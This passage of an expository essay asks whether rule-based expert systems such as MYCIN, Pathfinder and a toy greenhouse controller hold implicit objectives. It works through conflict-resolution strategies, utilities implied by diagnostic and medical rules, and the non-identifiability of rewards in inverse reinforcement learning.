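
On Tuesday only the recency strategies give a different result. The newest fact is now the dry soil, which Rules 1 and 2 share, so LEX compares their second-newest facts. Rule 2 has the mould and Rule 1 has no second fact, so LEX selects Rule 2. MEA compares the first conditions, which are dry soil for Rule 1 (tag 4) and mould for Rule 2 (tag 2), so it selects Rule 1. If the developer had put the soil before the mould in Rule 2, the first conditions would have tied and MEA would also have selected Rule 2.

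The default strategy in CLIPS puts newly matched rules at the top of the queue. If all four priorities were equal, Rules 1 and 2 would both go to the top on Tuesday, when the dry-soil fact arrives, and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

### The case for a hidden objective

The grower can do only one job, and the four rules do not rank a gas alarm against frost or mould, so the conflict resolution strategy determines which job is done. Anyone who watched the program with priorities switched on would correctly conclude that it puts gas safety ahead of the plants, although no rule contains that comparison.

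Developers also rely on the strategy to get the right answers. The *CLIPS User's Guide* advises anyone who runs another developer's expert system to use the developer's settings, because otherwise the system's operation may be "inefficient or even incorrect". Changing the strategy could make the answers incorrect only if the developer had relied on it to determine part of the result.

Rule 2, for example, is an exception to Rule 1, since wet leaves encourage mould, but the developer did not add "and the leaves have no mould" to Rule 1. Specificity makes the exception override the general rule, as the developer intended. But specificity also ranks rules about unrelated matters. It puts watering the roots ahead of shutting off the gas merely because Rule 2 has one more condition, which surely nobody intended.

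Priority numbers are the best evidence of a preference, because a programmer often chooses them with a result in mind. Rule 4 has a priority of 10 because a gas explosion is worse than a frosted tomato plant. Similarly, *about clips*, an introduction to CLIPS, suggests giving output rules a high priority, or salience, so that the program prints each result as soon as it has one. Other rule engines also use priorities. Red Hat's *Conflict Resolver Strategy*, part of the documentation for a commercial rule engine, describes salience as the basis of the default strategy.

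Even so, a priority number contains much less information than a score for outcomes. Rule 4 would also win with a priority of 1 or 1,000, so its priority of 10 does not show how much worse an explosion is than a frosted plant. It also does not show why the rule comes first. In *Meta-Level Knowledge*, Davis and Buchanan object that priorities reduce "incommensurate factors to a single number" and leave no record of how anyone arrived at it.

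Suppose one group of rules has priority 6 and another has priority 5. A reader of the code cannot tell whether the first group ranks higher because it is more likely to be useful or because it must run before the second group however useful it is. The difference matters when somebody changes the numbers. If the first group must run first, but a programmer lowers it to 4 because new evidence makes its rules look less useful, the second group will run first and the program will have a bug. The priorities reflected something the designers wanted, but the programmer could not tell what it was from the numbers alone.

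### Ranking rules and ranking results

Changing a rule's action can show whether a system has a preference among rules or among results. If Rule 3 opened every window instead of lighting the heater, with the conditions of all four greenhouse rules unchanged, it would kill the plants on a frosty night. LEX would still select Rule 3 on Monday, because it uses time tags and conditions to choose a rule, never the rule's action. Selection by specificity or order of entry would not change either. Rule 4 would also keep its priority of 10 if someone made its action pointless, until a programmer revised the number. A system that chose by comparing results would respond to such a change without anyone adjusting its priorities.

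The word "preferred" can obscure the fact that conflict resolution ranks instantiations, which are matches between a rule and some facts, rather than outcomes. LispWorks' *KnowledgeWorks and Prolog User Guide* defines its LEX function as returning true if one instantiation "is preferred to" another. LispWorks also provides a reversed version of most of its criteria, so a developer can favour the oldest facts or the least specific rule by putting a minus sign in front of a criterion. This reverses the ranking of instantiations, but it does not change a system's aim from saving plants to killing them.

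A system can also work without choosing among rules. Covrigaru and Kieras (1987), in *PPS*, blame conflict resolution for obscure interactions between rules that make programs hard to write. Their "parsimonious production system", PPS, applies every rule that can apply, as the teaching notes *Conflict Resolution Strategy* point out. With the greenhouse rules, such a system would tell the grower to do all four jobs, including lighting the gas heater and shutting off the gas. To prevent this, the developer would have to add "and the gas alarm is off" to Rule 3, which would put the trade-off in a rule where anyone could read it. A conflict resolution strategy therefore contains only the trade-offs that the developer has not written into the rules.

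MYCIN shows that an observer can infer too much from the order in which a program does things. Clancey explains that MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. The people who wrote the rules had no control over it. Rule 535 concerned alcoholism and Rule 543 concerned steroids, so the program would consider alcoholism first. A doctor using the program could easily have concluded that alcoholism was the more important risk, but it came first only because its rule had a lower number.

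MYCIN's engine departed from numerical order in at least one case. According to *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's book, it looked for a chain of rules that could settle the matter with complete certainty before evaluating the other rules. This preference was deliberate, but it concerned how to reach an answer and did not depend on what the answer was.

Rule order usually affected MYCIN's questions more than its conclusion, because MYCIN ran all the relevant rules. If two rules support the same organism with certainty factors of .4 and .3, the combined factor is .58 in either order (.4 + .3 × .6 or .3 + .4 × .7).

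MYCIN was designed to run every rule because, according to Davis and King, it was very important in its field to collect all relevant data and consider all possibilities. This made consultations long, at between 20 and 70 questions by the estimate in *Additional Knowledge Structures*. Someone had therefore judged that missing a piece of evidence was worse than taking up more of a doctor's time. That judgment is a preference about outcomes, and it is part of MYCIN's strategy. It explains why the program was exhaustive, but not why it asked about alcoholism before steroids.

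### What a utility function for recency would have to contain

Someone who thinks the program has a hidden objective could reply that the strategy need not mention outcomes, as long as the program behaves as though it were ranking them. An economist would try to represent this behaviour with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the program always picks the available outcome with the highest number.

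For priority, this is easy. Give "shut off the gas" a 1 and the other three jobs a 0, and the function predicts the choice on both evenings. Under LEX, however, the program lights the heater on Monday although it could have told the grower to water the roots. So, writing F for the four facts,

u(heater, F) > u(roots, F).

On Tuesday the facts and the available jobs are the same, but the program chooses the roots, so

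u(roots, F) > u(heater, F).

No function can satisfy both. The only difference between the evenings is the order in which the facts arrived, so the description of the outcome has to include that order. "The grower lights the heater" must become "the grower lights the heater after the program learned of the frost last". Once the time tags are part of the outcome, a suitable function exists. For each job, take the rule that recommends it and add up

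u = Σ 2^t

where t runs over the time tags of the facts that the rule matches.

| Job | Utility on Monday | Utility on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Water the bed | 2¹ = 2 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Water the roots by hand | 2² + 2¹ = 6 | 2² + 2⁴ = 20 |
| Light the gas heater | 2⁴ = 16 | 2¹ = 2 |
| Shut off the gas | 2³ = 8 | 2³ = 8 |

Choosing the highest number selects the heater on Monday and the roots on Tuesday, as LEX does. Powers of 2 work because each one is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, so older facts matter only when the newer ones tie. If no rule uses the same fact twice, the formula reproduces the whole recency step of LEX.

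The program does maximise something in one sense, but the formula only restates LEX in another notation. It contains nothing about tomatoes, frost or gas, and it would assign the same numbers if the actions in all four rules were replaced. The four facts can arrive in 24 orders, and the program shuts off the gas only in the six where the alarm comes last. An owner who studied the formula to find out what the program was trying to achieve would learn only that it acts on the newest facts.

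Adding the order of arrival also makes the claim that the program has a utility function much weaker. With these four facts and no information about their order, a utility function without ties must pick the same job every time, so it can describe only four patterns of behaviour. Recency is not one of them, and observing the program on Monday and Tuesday would be enough to refute the claim. With the order included, the program could choose any of four jobs in each of 24 cases, which gives 4²⁴ patterns, or about 280 trillion. Some utility function fits every one of them, since one can always give the chosen job a 1 and the rest a 0. No behaviour in these cases could then count against the claim. (The same problem arises when people try to represent behaviour in general by rewards.)

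A better defence of recency is that the order in which facts arrive carries information. A new fact often reflects a change in the world, and a program meant to get the best result should take such changes into account. On this view, the time tags are evidence about the outcome and need not be part of it. That is reasonable when a new soil reading replaces an old one. But on Monday and Tuesday all four facts are still true when the program chooses, and a forecast that arrives after the alarm does not make the alarm less urgent.

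Deleting the frost forecast on Tuesday evening and retyping it unchanged tests this defence. The forecast gets a time tag of 5, Rule 3 rises to 2⁵ = 32, and the program's advice is to light the heater, although the grower has learned nothing new about the weather. Davis and King describe programmers who deliberately used this effect by having a program reassert data it already held so that the right rule would fire next. They also point out that recency makes a new rule's behaviour harder to predict, because its place in the ranking depends mainly on something outside the rule.

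### Meta-rules

Meta-rules, which choose among other rules, lie somewhere between a fixed strategy and a stated preference. Davis and Buchanan print four that they wrote for MYCIN. In paraphrase:

- If the culture does not come from a sterile source, rules that refer to an earlier organism which may be the same as the current one will definitely not be useful.
- If the infection is a pelvic abscess, rules that mention *Enterobacteriaceae* should probably (.4) come before rules that mention gram-positive rods.
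- Rules that do not mention the current goal in their conditions should come before rules that do.
- Rules about positive cultures should come before rules about negative cultures.

When MYCIN works on a goal, it collects the relevant rules and then checks for meta-rules about that goal, which can remove rules from the list or reorder it. The program then runs the remaining rules. Since meta-rules can conflict, each may carry a certainty factor, and the program weighs them with the same arithmetic it uses for medical evidence.

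This clearly improves on a bare priority number. A doctor who asks why the program tried one group of rules first can learn from the second meta-rule that the pelvic abscess was the reason. An engineer who disagrees can edit that one rule without searching the program for every 6 and 5. Meta-rules also pick out rules by examining their content, so a developer could write a meta-rule that depends on what a rule recommends. Such a meta-rule could pass the test with the heater and the windows, which LEX fails.

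The four MYCIN examples do not show a preference about what happens to the patient. Davis and Buchanan call the examples' conclusions judgements of "utility", but not in the economist's sense. For them, even a valid rule has low utility if it will probably fail, perhaps after a lot of computation, whether or not its conclusion would be good news for the patient. The reasons are also incomplete. The second meta-rule gives the condition for trying *Enterobacteriaceae* first but not the reason, much as the tetracycline rule leaves out the stained teeth. Those bacteria may be more common in such abscesses, or they may be more dangerous to miss. Only the second reason would involve a preference about what happens to the patient.

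*Additional Knowledge Structures* describes a kind of meta-rule that would have to include such a preference. MYCIN's control structure did not account for time, and in an emergency doctors cannot stop to collect a full history. A program for those conditions, or one with far more rules, would need meta-rules that estimate how long it takes to gather data and run rules, and weigh that time against the benefit. Before asking a fortieth question, the program would have to compare the value of the answer with the harm the delay might do to the patient. Its developers would then have to state how much delay a better diagnosis is worth. MYCIN's developers could leave this figure out because they designed their program as if there were always time to ask.

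## Recovering an objective from a set of rules

MYCIN's long consultations implied a penalty for delay that its developers never wrote down. It may be possible to infer such a penalty from a program's rules. This requires calculating the best behaviour for a given objective and comparing it with what the rules prescribe. For fault-finding in engines, the calculation is short enough to fit on a page.

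### The motorcycle mechanics

Kalagnanam and Henrion (1988), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, asked three experienced mechanics which parts of a motorcycle engine they would test, and in what order, for each of five symptoms. They told the mechanics that the aim was to find the fault as quickly as possible. One mechanic refused to give any rules. He claimed that the right tests would locate the fault exactly, but he could not describe them. The other two gave an order for each symptom and estimated how long each test took and how often each part was at fault.

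Kalagnanam and Henrion assumed that exactly one part is faulty, that a test shows for certain whether its part works, and that the time a test takes doesn't depend on when it is done. Under these assumptions, the quickest order on average is to test parts from the lowest c/p to the highest, where c is the time a part's test takes and p is the probability that the part has failed.

The proof works by swapping neighbours. Suppose a mechanic tests part j and then part k. Let R be the probability that the search gets as far as this pair, which means that no earlier part was faulty. The expected cost of the two tests is

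c_j × R + c_k × (R − p_j)

because the mechanic goes on to k only if j works. In the opposite order, the expected cost is

c_k × R + c_j × (R − p_k)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves c_j × p_k − c_k × p_j, so testing j first takes less time exactly when c_j/p_j is less than c_k/p_k. The swap does not affect the time spent on any other test. Swapping therefore saves time whenever a part with a higher ratio comes just before a part with a lower one, and no further saving is possible once the ratios run from lowest to highest.

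One mechanic gave these figures for poor idling caused by the carburettor:

| Part to test | Minutes | Probability of fault | c/p | Mechanic's order | Quickest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle-speed adjustment | 15 | .263 | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged speed jet | 30 | .105 | 286 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | .526 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the pump | 30 | .105 | 286 | 4 | 4 |

(The published table gives 206 where 30/.105 is 286. This looks like a slip, and it does not alter the order.)

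The expected time for each order is the sum of the test times, each multiplied by the probability that the mechanic gets that far:

- Mechanic's order: 15 + 30 × .736 + 15 × .631 + 30 × .105 ≈ 50 minutes
- Quickest order: 15 + 15 × .473 + 30 × .210 + 30 × .105 ≈ 32 minutes

The mechanic checked the speed jet, which takes half an hour and is rarely the cause, before looking for an air leak, which takes 15 minutes and is the cause more than half the time. Swapping just those two tests saves about 14 minutes of the 18-minute difference.

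The calculated orders reduced the expected time by an average of 14 per cent across both mechanics and all five symptoms. In three of the ten comparisons the mechanic's rule was already as quick as possible, while in another the calculated order cut the time from 18.5 minutes to 9.

The estimates were rough, so Kalagnanam and Henrion tested how wrong they could be without changing the result. They gave every estimate an error factor s, with a 70 per cent chance that the true value lay between the estimate divided by s and the estimate multiplied by s. The calculated orders kept their advantage up to a factor of about 2.5. For a test estimated at 10 minutes, that factor gives a range of 4 to 25 minutes. Inaccurate estimates are therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference.

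### What the mechanics may have wanted

The mechanics' reactions gave only partial support to the natural conclusion that they wanted to be quick and did it imperfectly. The mechanic who supplied the carburettor figures was a little surprised by the calculated order, but once he had heard the explanation he readily agreed that it was better at minimising the expected time. The other mechanic accepted that the calculated orders were feasible but still rejected them. He thought it more desirable to follow a causal path through the engine, as his own orders did.

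Kalagnanam and Henrion concede that the mechanics may have had a different objective. They find it more than plausible that such sequences evolved over the years to bring in money, by prolonging the diagnosis for as long as the customer would find reasonable.

The carburettor figures fit this suggestion well. The four tests can be done in 24 orders, with expected times from 32 to 77 minutes. If customers would accept an average of at most 50 minutes, no order they would accept takes longer than the mechanic's. A mechanic skilfully pursuing revenue would therefore follow the same rule as one clumsily pursuing speed.

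A mechanic skilfully pursuing speed would also choose this order if he held different beliefs about the faults. With the same test times but fault probabilities of .30, .40, .15 and .15, the ratios are 50, 75, 100 and 200, which makes his order the quickest. This explanation is unlikely, because he would have had to understate the probability of trouble with speed jets by a factor of nearly four when he gave his estimates. But someone who knew only his rule, and not his estimates, could not rule it out. Kalagnanam and Henrion could measure a shortfall because they asked for the probabilities and times separately and specified the aim themselves.

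### Prices implied by medical rules

In the motorcycle study, time was the only quantity to minimize. Medical decisions usually involve several kinds of harm and benefit, and a rule that chooses between them implies how much each counts relative to the others. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) starts with the benefits and risks of testing and treatment, and derives the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing.

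The simplest version has no test. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and C the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The same formula works backwards. If a doctor's rule is to treat above a certain probability, that threshold gives the ratio of C to B.

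A real example comes from reminder systems, which prompt doctors about such things as an overdue test. *Representing CARE Rules in a Decision-theoretic Formalism* (Wagner, Overhage and colleagues, 1996) reported that developers had a rule of thumb not to write a reminder that is a false alarm more than 66 per cent of the time. If developers stop at that point because further reminders would do more harm than good, then C ÷ (B + C) is .34, and C is about half of B. On that assumption, the rule of thumb implies that a false alarm does about half as much harm as a true alarm does good, although developers could follow it without saying so.

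In *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986) used decision theory to evaluate a single MYCIN rule that links a situation to an action, with calculations and plots from an automated tool. They hoped that combining heuristic rules with decision theory would help expert systems justify their decisions.

The tetracycline rule, which protects children's teeth, shows what this kind of analysis can reveal. The figures here are invented. Give healthy survival a utility of 1, death 0, and survival with stained teeth 1 − k, so that k is the risk of death someone would accept to avoid the stains. Tetracycline saves the patient with probability T, another drug does so with probability A, and half the children who survive on tetracycline have stained teeth. Withholding tetracycline is then the better choice if

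k > (T − A) ÷ (0.5 × T)

| Infection | T | A | Withholding is better if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | .9999 | .9998 | .0002 |
| Grave | .80 | .60 | .50 |

For a slight infection, the rule suits anyone who would accept a risk of death of 2 in 10,000 to avoid stained teeth. Doctors who also applied it strictly in the grave case would be treating stained teeth as at least half as bad as death, and hardly any parent would agree with that. It is much more likely that the people who wrote the rule did not have the grave case in mind. But that judgement depends on knowing how people feel about children and teeth, because the rule is equally compatible with an author who did care that much about teeth.

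The calculation also depends on having the right probabilities, and a rule-based program may work with very odd ones. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) points out that when MYCIN suggested a treatment, it in effect used certainty factors in place of the relative probabilities of diseases. A certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes belief in a disease and does not include how common the disease is. MYCIN therefore treated all infections as equally common, although the prevalence of diseases often differs by many orders of magnitude.

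Suppose a program of this sort treats a patient for a rare disease when the evidence supports that disease and a common one equally. If the common disease is a hundred times more frequent, an observer who assumes the program uses the correct odds will wrongly infer a strong preference, that missing the rare disease is at least a hundred times as bad as treating it needlessly. The program's rules leave out this difference in frequency and so make the two diseases equally likely, which means its choice implies only that missing the rare disease is at least as bad as treating it needlessly.

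Some rules list their cases in order of preference, whereas LEX selected the greenhouse rules only because a fact was new. Wagner and colleagues studied 21 rules, containing 184 reminders, from a hospital system that used the rule language CARE. A typical rule lists cases and sends the reminder for the first one that applies. In a rule about high blood pressure, all the reminders to increase ACE inhibitors came first, followed by those for calcium-channel blockers and then beta-blockers. This order reflected the preference of the engineer who wrote the rule, which was based on the clinical literature.

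Wagner and colleagues worked out how to translate such a rule into a decision model. Each reminder becomes an option with four possible outcomes, since it may or may not be appropriate and the doctor may or may not heed it. Each outcome has a utility, reduced by a penalty for interrupting the doctor. Finally, the engineer checks that the utilities agree with the order of the cases. The resulting model behaves exactly as the rule did.

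Many different utilities would fit this order, however. Suppose an appropriate reminder about the three drug types has a utility of 3, 2 and 1, and an inappropriate one has 0. Utilities of 100, 2 and 1 would fit just as well. The difference matters once the program allows for errors in the patient's record. If the ACE inhibitor reminder has a 60 per cent chance of being appropriate and the calcium-channel blocker reminder has a 95 per cent chance, their expected utilities are 1.8 and 1.9 under the first set, so the program would choose the calcium-channel blocker. Under the second set they are 60 and 1.9, so it would choose the ACE inhibitor. Wagner and colleagues had not yet collected the utilities for these reminders when they wrote, but they had determined the utilities of reminders in earlier studies and were optimistic that it could be done here too.

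### Pathfinder's stated utilities

The developers of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, collected utilities. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes their first version, which was rule-based and ignored the uncertainty in the links between observations and diseases. Certainty factors might have helped with that. But the program also worked through its rules in a fixed order, so it asked many questions that did not help distinguish between the diseases still under consideration. This frustrated Nathwani, the team's main expert in pathology, and the team abandoned the rules.

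The later program covered more than 60 diseases and contained over 14,000 probabilities. For every pair of diseases it also had a utility u(j, k), the value of the situation in which the patient has disease j and receives the diagnosis k. The expected utility of diagnosis k is

EU(k) = Σ p(j) × u(j, k)

where the sum runs over all the diseases j, and p(j) is the probability of disease j given what the pathologist has observed. The best diagnosis is the one with the highest expected utility, which need not be the most probable one.

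The team took the utilities from Nathwani, who imagined himself as the patient. They asked what he would pay to avoid various small risks of death, and arrived at $20 per micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, that outcome was as bad as 5 micromorts and had a utility of 1 − .000005 = .999995. For grave outcomes, such as having Hodgkin's disease (a cancer) but being diagnosed with mononucleosis (a benign infection), he imagined a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly. The team derived the utility from the highest risk of death at which he would still take the pill.

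These numbers are explicit in a way that nothing in MYCIN was, and they exposed a problem that rules had hidden. Heckerman and colleagues found that replacing one patient's utilities with another's could significantly change the diagnosis. Suppose there are only two possible diseases, mononucleosis with a probability of .9 and Hodgkin's with .1. Diagnosing Hodgkin's is then better only for a patient who considers a missed cancer more than nine times as bad as needless treatment. The team did not think a pathologist or a program should make that judgement for the patient, so they stopped Pathfinder from recommending diagnoses and had it display probabilities and suggest what to look at next.

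Pathfinder estimated how much each further observation would improve the expected utility of the diagnosis, subtracted the observation's cost, and suggested the one with the highest result. In an informal study, the team replaced Nathwani's utilities with a scheme that gave 1 if the disease and the diagnosis were both benign or both malignant, and 0 otherwise. The suggestions were often similar to those made with the original utilities. Anyone trying to infer Pathfinder's objective from its suggestions would have had trouble telling Nathwani's careful scale of human suffering from the two-value scheme, even though both were available in writing.

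The evaluations were favourable, but they tested the probabilities more than the utilities. After the rule-based version, the team tried the Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability for combining evidence. They then switched the program to a simple form of Bayes' theorem without telling Nathwani, who exclaimed after several cases that its accuracy had improved significantly. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 1988) formally confirmed the advantage of Bayes' theorem. A later evaluation found the most developed version at least as accurate as Nathwani himself. Since the team had dropped the rule-based version after informal trials, these comparisons do not show how much a stated objective contributed.

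### Many rewards for one policy

Computer scientists call the general task of inferring a reward function from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it, while the inverse problem starts with the policy. Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a suitable reward. They also expected a reward function to describe behaviour much more compactly than a list of actions.

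Finding some reward that fits is trivial, just as some utility function fits any pattern of jobs in the greenhouse. For any policy π, set

r(s, a) = 1 if a is the action that π takes in situation s, and 0 otherwise.

Following π then earns the maximum reward at every step. For the greenhouse controller, this reward is only the policy table written in another form. A reward of 0 for every action also fits any policy, since no action earns more than another.

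Ng and Russell showed that a reward is compatible with a policy exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, and that usually infinitely many rewards do. To choose one, they looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes a reward of 0 everywhere, under which all policies do equally well. But the analyst decides that a large margin makes a good explanation, and someone can act on a slight preference.

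The compatible rewards can differ in ways that seem to reverse the objective. For example, suppose a greenhouse bed is either moist or dry at the start of each hour. It ends the hour moist if it is watered and dry if it is not. The original reward is 1 for each hour the bed starts moist, and each hour of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The altered reward adds 5 whenever the bed starts an hour moist and subtracts 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 whenever it ends the hour moist.

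| What happens in the hour | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| A moist bed stays moist | 1 | 1.5 |
| A moist bed dries out | 1 | 6 |
| A dry bed gets water | 0 | −4.5 |
| A dry bed stays dry | 0 | 0 |

The best policy under both rewards is to water every hour, even though the altered reward appears to give a large reward for neglect and to punish watering. Under the altered reward, keeping a moist bed moist earns 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 and so on, which comes to 15. Letting it dry out once and then resuming earns 6 − 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.81 × 15 ≈ 14.1. The altered reward adds at the start of one hour what it already took away at the end of the hour before, so over the long run the additions depend only on where the bed began. This kind of change is called *potential shaping*, and one can make it by assigning any set of numbers to the situations.

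An observer who picked the altered reward would predict the controller's behaviour perfectly in this greenhouse. In one where beds stay moist for two hours without water, the numbers would no longer cancel in the same way, so the two rewards could have different optimal policies.

### Acceptable behaviours that no Markov reward fits

Any single policy has some reward that fits it, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that a set of acceptable policies may have none. The result concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. To fit a set, a reward must make every acceptable policy equally good and every other policy worse.

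A greenhouse with two tanks of feed, A and B, shows how this can fail. The grower feeds the plants every morning and evening from either tank, but using both tanks on the same day clogs the pipes. The acceptable policies are therefore to use A both times or B both times. The rewards for using A and B are a₁ and b₁ in the morning, and a₂ and b₂ in the evening.

| Morning, evening | Total reward | Acceptable |
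|---|---|---|
| A, A | a₁ + a₂ | Yes |
| B, B | b₁ + b₂ | Yes |
| A, B | a₁ + b₂ | No |
| B, A | b₁ + a₂ | No |

The first two totals add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the last two. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second, so no choice of the four numbers works. Giving the evening less weight than the morning doesn't change this, because it reduces the evening terms by the same proportion in every row.

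Abel and colleagues found similar failures when they specified a task by an ordering of policies or of whole histories instead. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists.

In the greenhouse example, the solution is to include the morning's choice in the evening's state. A reward can then favor using the same tank again. Expert systems routinely do the same thing. The engine can keep the morning's choice in working memory, and a single rule, "in the evening, use this morning's tank", covers the whole requirement. So the result does not prove that rules can express aims that rewards cannot. But anyone looking for an objective must first decide what counts as the current state, and if they choose poorly, there may be no objective that fits the rules. A medical guideline that allows either of two courses of drugs but forbids switching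 between them has the same structure as the two tanks.

### Preferences and mistakes

So far the search for a reward has assumed that the observed policy is the best one for its objective. That is doubtful, since at least one of the motorcycle mechanics agreed that he could have done better. But if an observer allows for mistakes, even more objectives fit the observed policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann examine this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into behaviour, competently or otherwise. An observer sees only the behaviour. The mechanic's order for the carburettor fits all of these combinations:

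- A perfect planner, with a reward for testing the parts in exactly that order.
- A planner that always does the worst thing possible, with a penalty for testing the parts in exactly that order.
- A planner that ignores its reward and always produces that order, with any reward at all.
- A fairly good planner that tends to follow the layout of the engine, with a reward for finding the fault quickly.

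Most people would choose the last of these, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not justify that choice. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The first three combinations each need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The last has to describe a real objective and a particular set of human failings and is probably longer, so Occam's razor would tend to favour a wrong answer.

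The proof is limited because this measure of length ignores fixed differences between programming languages, which can be large compared with a short rule. A narrower notion of simplicity, suited to human beings, might do better. But it would have to include assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these must come from outside the behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and mostly agree on them.

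When Kalagnanam and Henrion went back to the mechanics, they assumed that a man who said he wanted to be quick, and who accepted a proof that another order was quicker, had made a mistake. The assumption is sensible, but a mechanic who was stretching out the job could also have agreed politely. The greenhouse program put watering the roots ahead of shutting off the gas because the watering rule had one more condition, and we need the same kind of assumption to tell whether that was a bug or a preference.

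### Assumptions that make recovery possible

In practice, researchers recovering a reward usually start by assuming a specific model of how the agent makes mistakes. In the most common model, which economists and computer scientists call a softmax policy, the agent picks better actions more often than worse ones, and the odds between two actions depend on the difference in their long-run value. If a gardener waters a dry bed on nine days out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and watering is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more to her than leaving it dry. Her lapses are useful evidence because their frequency shows how strong the preference is.

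Even with this theory and a complete record of the agent's behaviour, a whole family of rewards remains. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for it. Without the time indices, it is

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ × E[ν(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, γ is the weight on the next step (0.9 in the greenhouse), and E[ν(s′)] is the average of ν over the situations that may come next. The function ν can assign any number to each situation, and each choice of ν yields a different reward. The last two terms are the potential shaping that made the greenhouse reward look inverted. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data removes this freedom. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards are also undetermined in cases the policy never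 reaches.

One way to get a single answer is to impose a normalisation, a constraint that only one reward in the family satisfies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) takes this approach. The chosen reward still fits the behaviour no better than the others in the family.

A more informative assumption is that the reward depends only on the situation and not on the action. According to the *Lecture Note*, this determines the reward up to an added constant when shaping with any non-constant ν makes the reward depend on the action. The two-state greenhouse meets this condition. In a dry bed, watering leads to a moist bed and waiting leads to a dry one, so the shaping term is the same for both actions only if ν has the same value for moist and dry. The assumption therefore rules out the altered reward, which gave −4.5 for watering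 a dry bed and 0 for leaving it. But the result is reliable only if the assumption is true. An owner who pays for water cares about the action as well as the bed, and using the method would make her thrift look like a weaker interest in moist soil.

Observing the same agent in several environments can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the effects of actions differ enough between environments (their transition matrices are linearly independent), the recovered reward will carry over to a new environment, even if it is not uniquely determined. *Efficient Reward Identification* instead adds assumptions about the reward's form, such as sparsity (the reward is zero in most cases). Sparsity is plausible for a task with a few important events, but less so for one with many small penalties.

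*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) deals with a player who responds to another player's policy. Recovering the responding player's exact reward from one fixed pair of policies can be impossible, so the goal is instead to find a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses. Such a reward is enough to predict the player's next move, but not to determine what the player values.

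Most of these methods work poorly on rule-based programs. The softmax formula requires every action to have a probability above zero. A greenhouse controller that opens the valve whenever the soil is dry gives the alternative a probability of exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the controller never lapses, so the strength of its preference can't be measured. Moving the program elsewhere doesn't help much if its rules are fixed. It would still open the valve in a greenhouse where doing so drained the bed, and no reward for moist soil could explain its behaviour in both places.

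Developers of expert systems can question the expert while they write the program, whereas these methods work without such questioning. Kalagnanam and Henrion recommend asking for the test times and failure rates and calculating the test order from them, instead of asking for the order. If a new tool cuts the test of the speed jet from 30 minutes to 5, the jet's ratio of test time to failure rate falls from 286 to 48, and it moves ahead of the idle-speed adjustment. A program that contained only the mechanic's rule would keep testing in the old order until someone asked him again.

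## Whether the objective lies in the program, its makers or the observer

If a new tool makes the mechanic's testing order obsolete, only people outside the program can notice. This suggests that the objective lies with the people who judge and repair the program. But an observer might say the objective is whatever goal best predicts the program's behaviour, and a programmer might look for it in a part of the code that could be edited to redirect the program.

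### Newell's knowledge level

The best-known account of goals from the observer's side in AI is Allen Newell's *The Knowledge Level* (1980). Newell argues that people can describe a computer at several levels, such as its circuits or its running program. Above these he puts the knowledge level, where the computer is described as an agent with a body, knowledge and goals. Under the one law that governs behaviour at this level, the principle of rationality, an agent selects any action that it knows will bring about one of its goals.

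Newell defines knowledge by the same law, as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that the law yields the agent's behaviour. The program contains only data structures and the processes that use them, so nobody could find this knowledge in it as a separate object.

An observer can often predict what MYCIN will prescribe by ascribing to it the goal of killing the patient's bacteria and the knowledge in a good textbook on infections. She doesn't need to have heard of its MONITOR or FINDOUT procedures. Newell considered MYCIN mainly a contribution at the knowledge level, because it captured what medical experts knew, and thought its backward chaining mattered much less.

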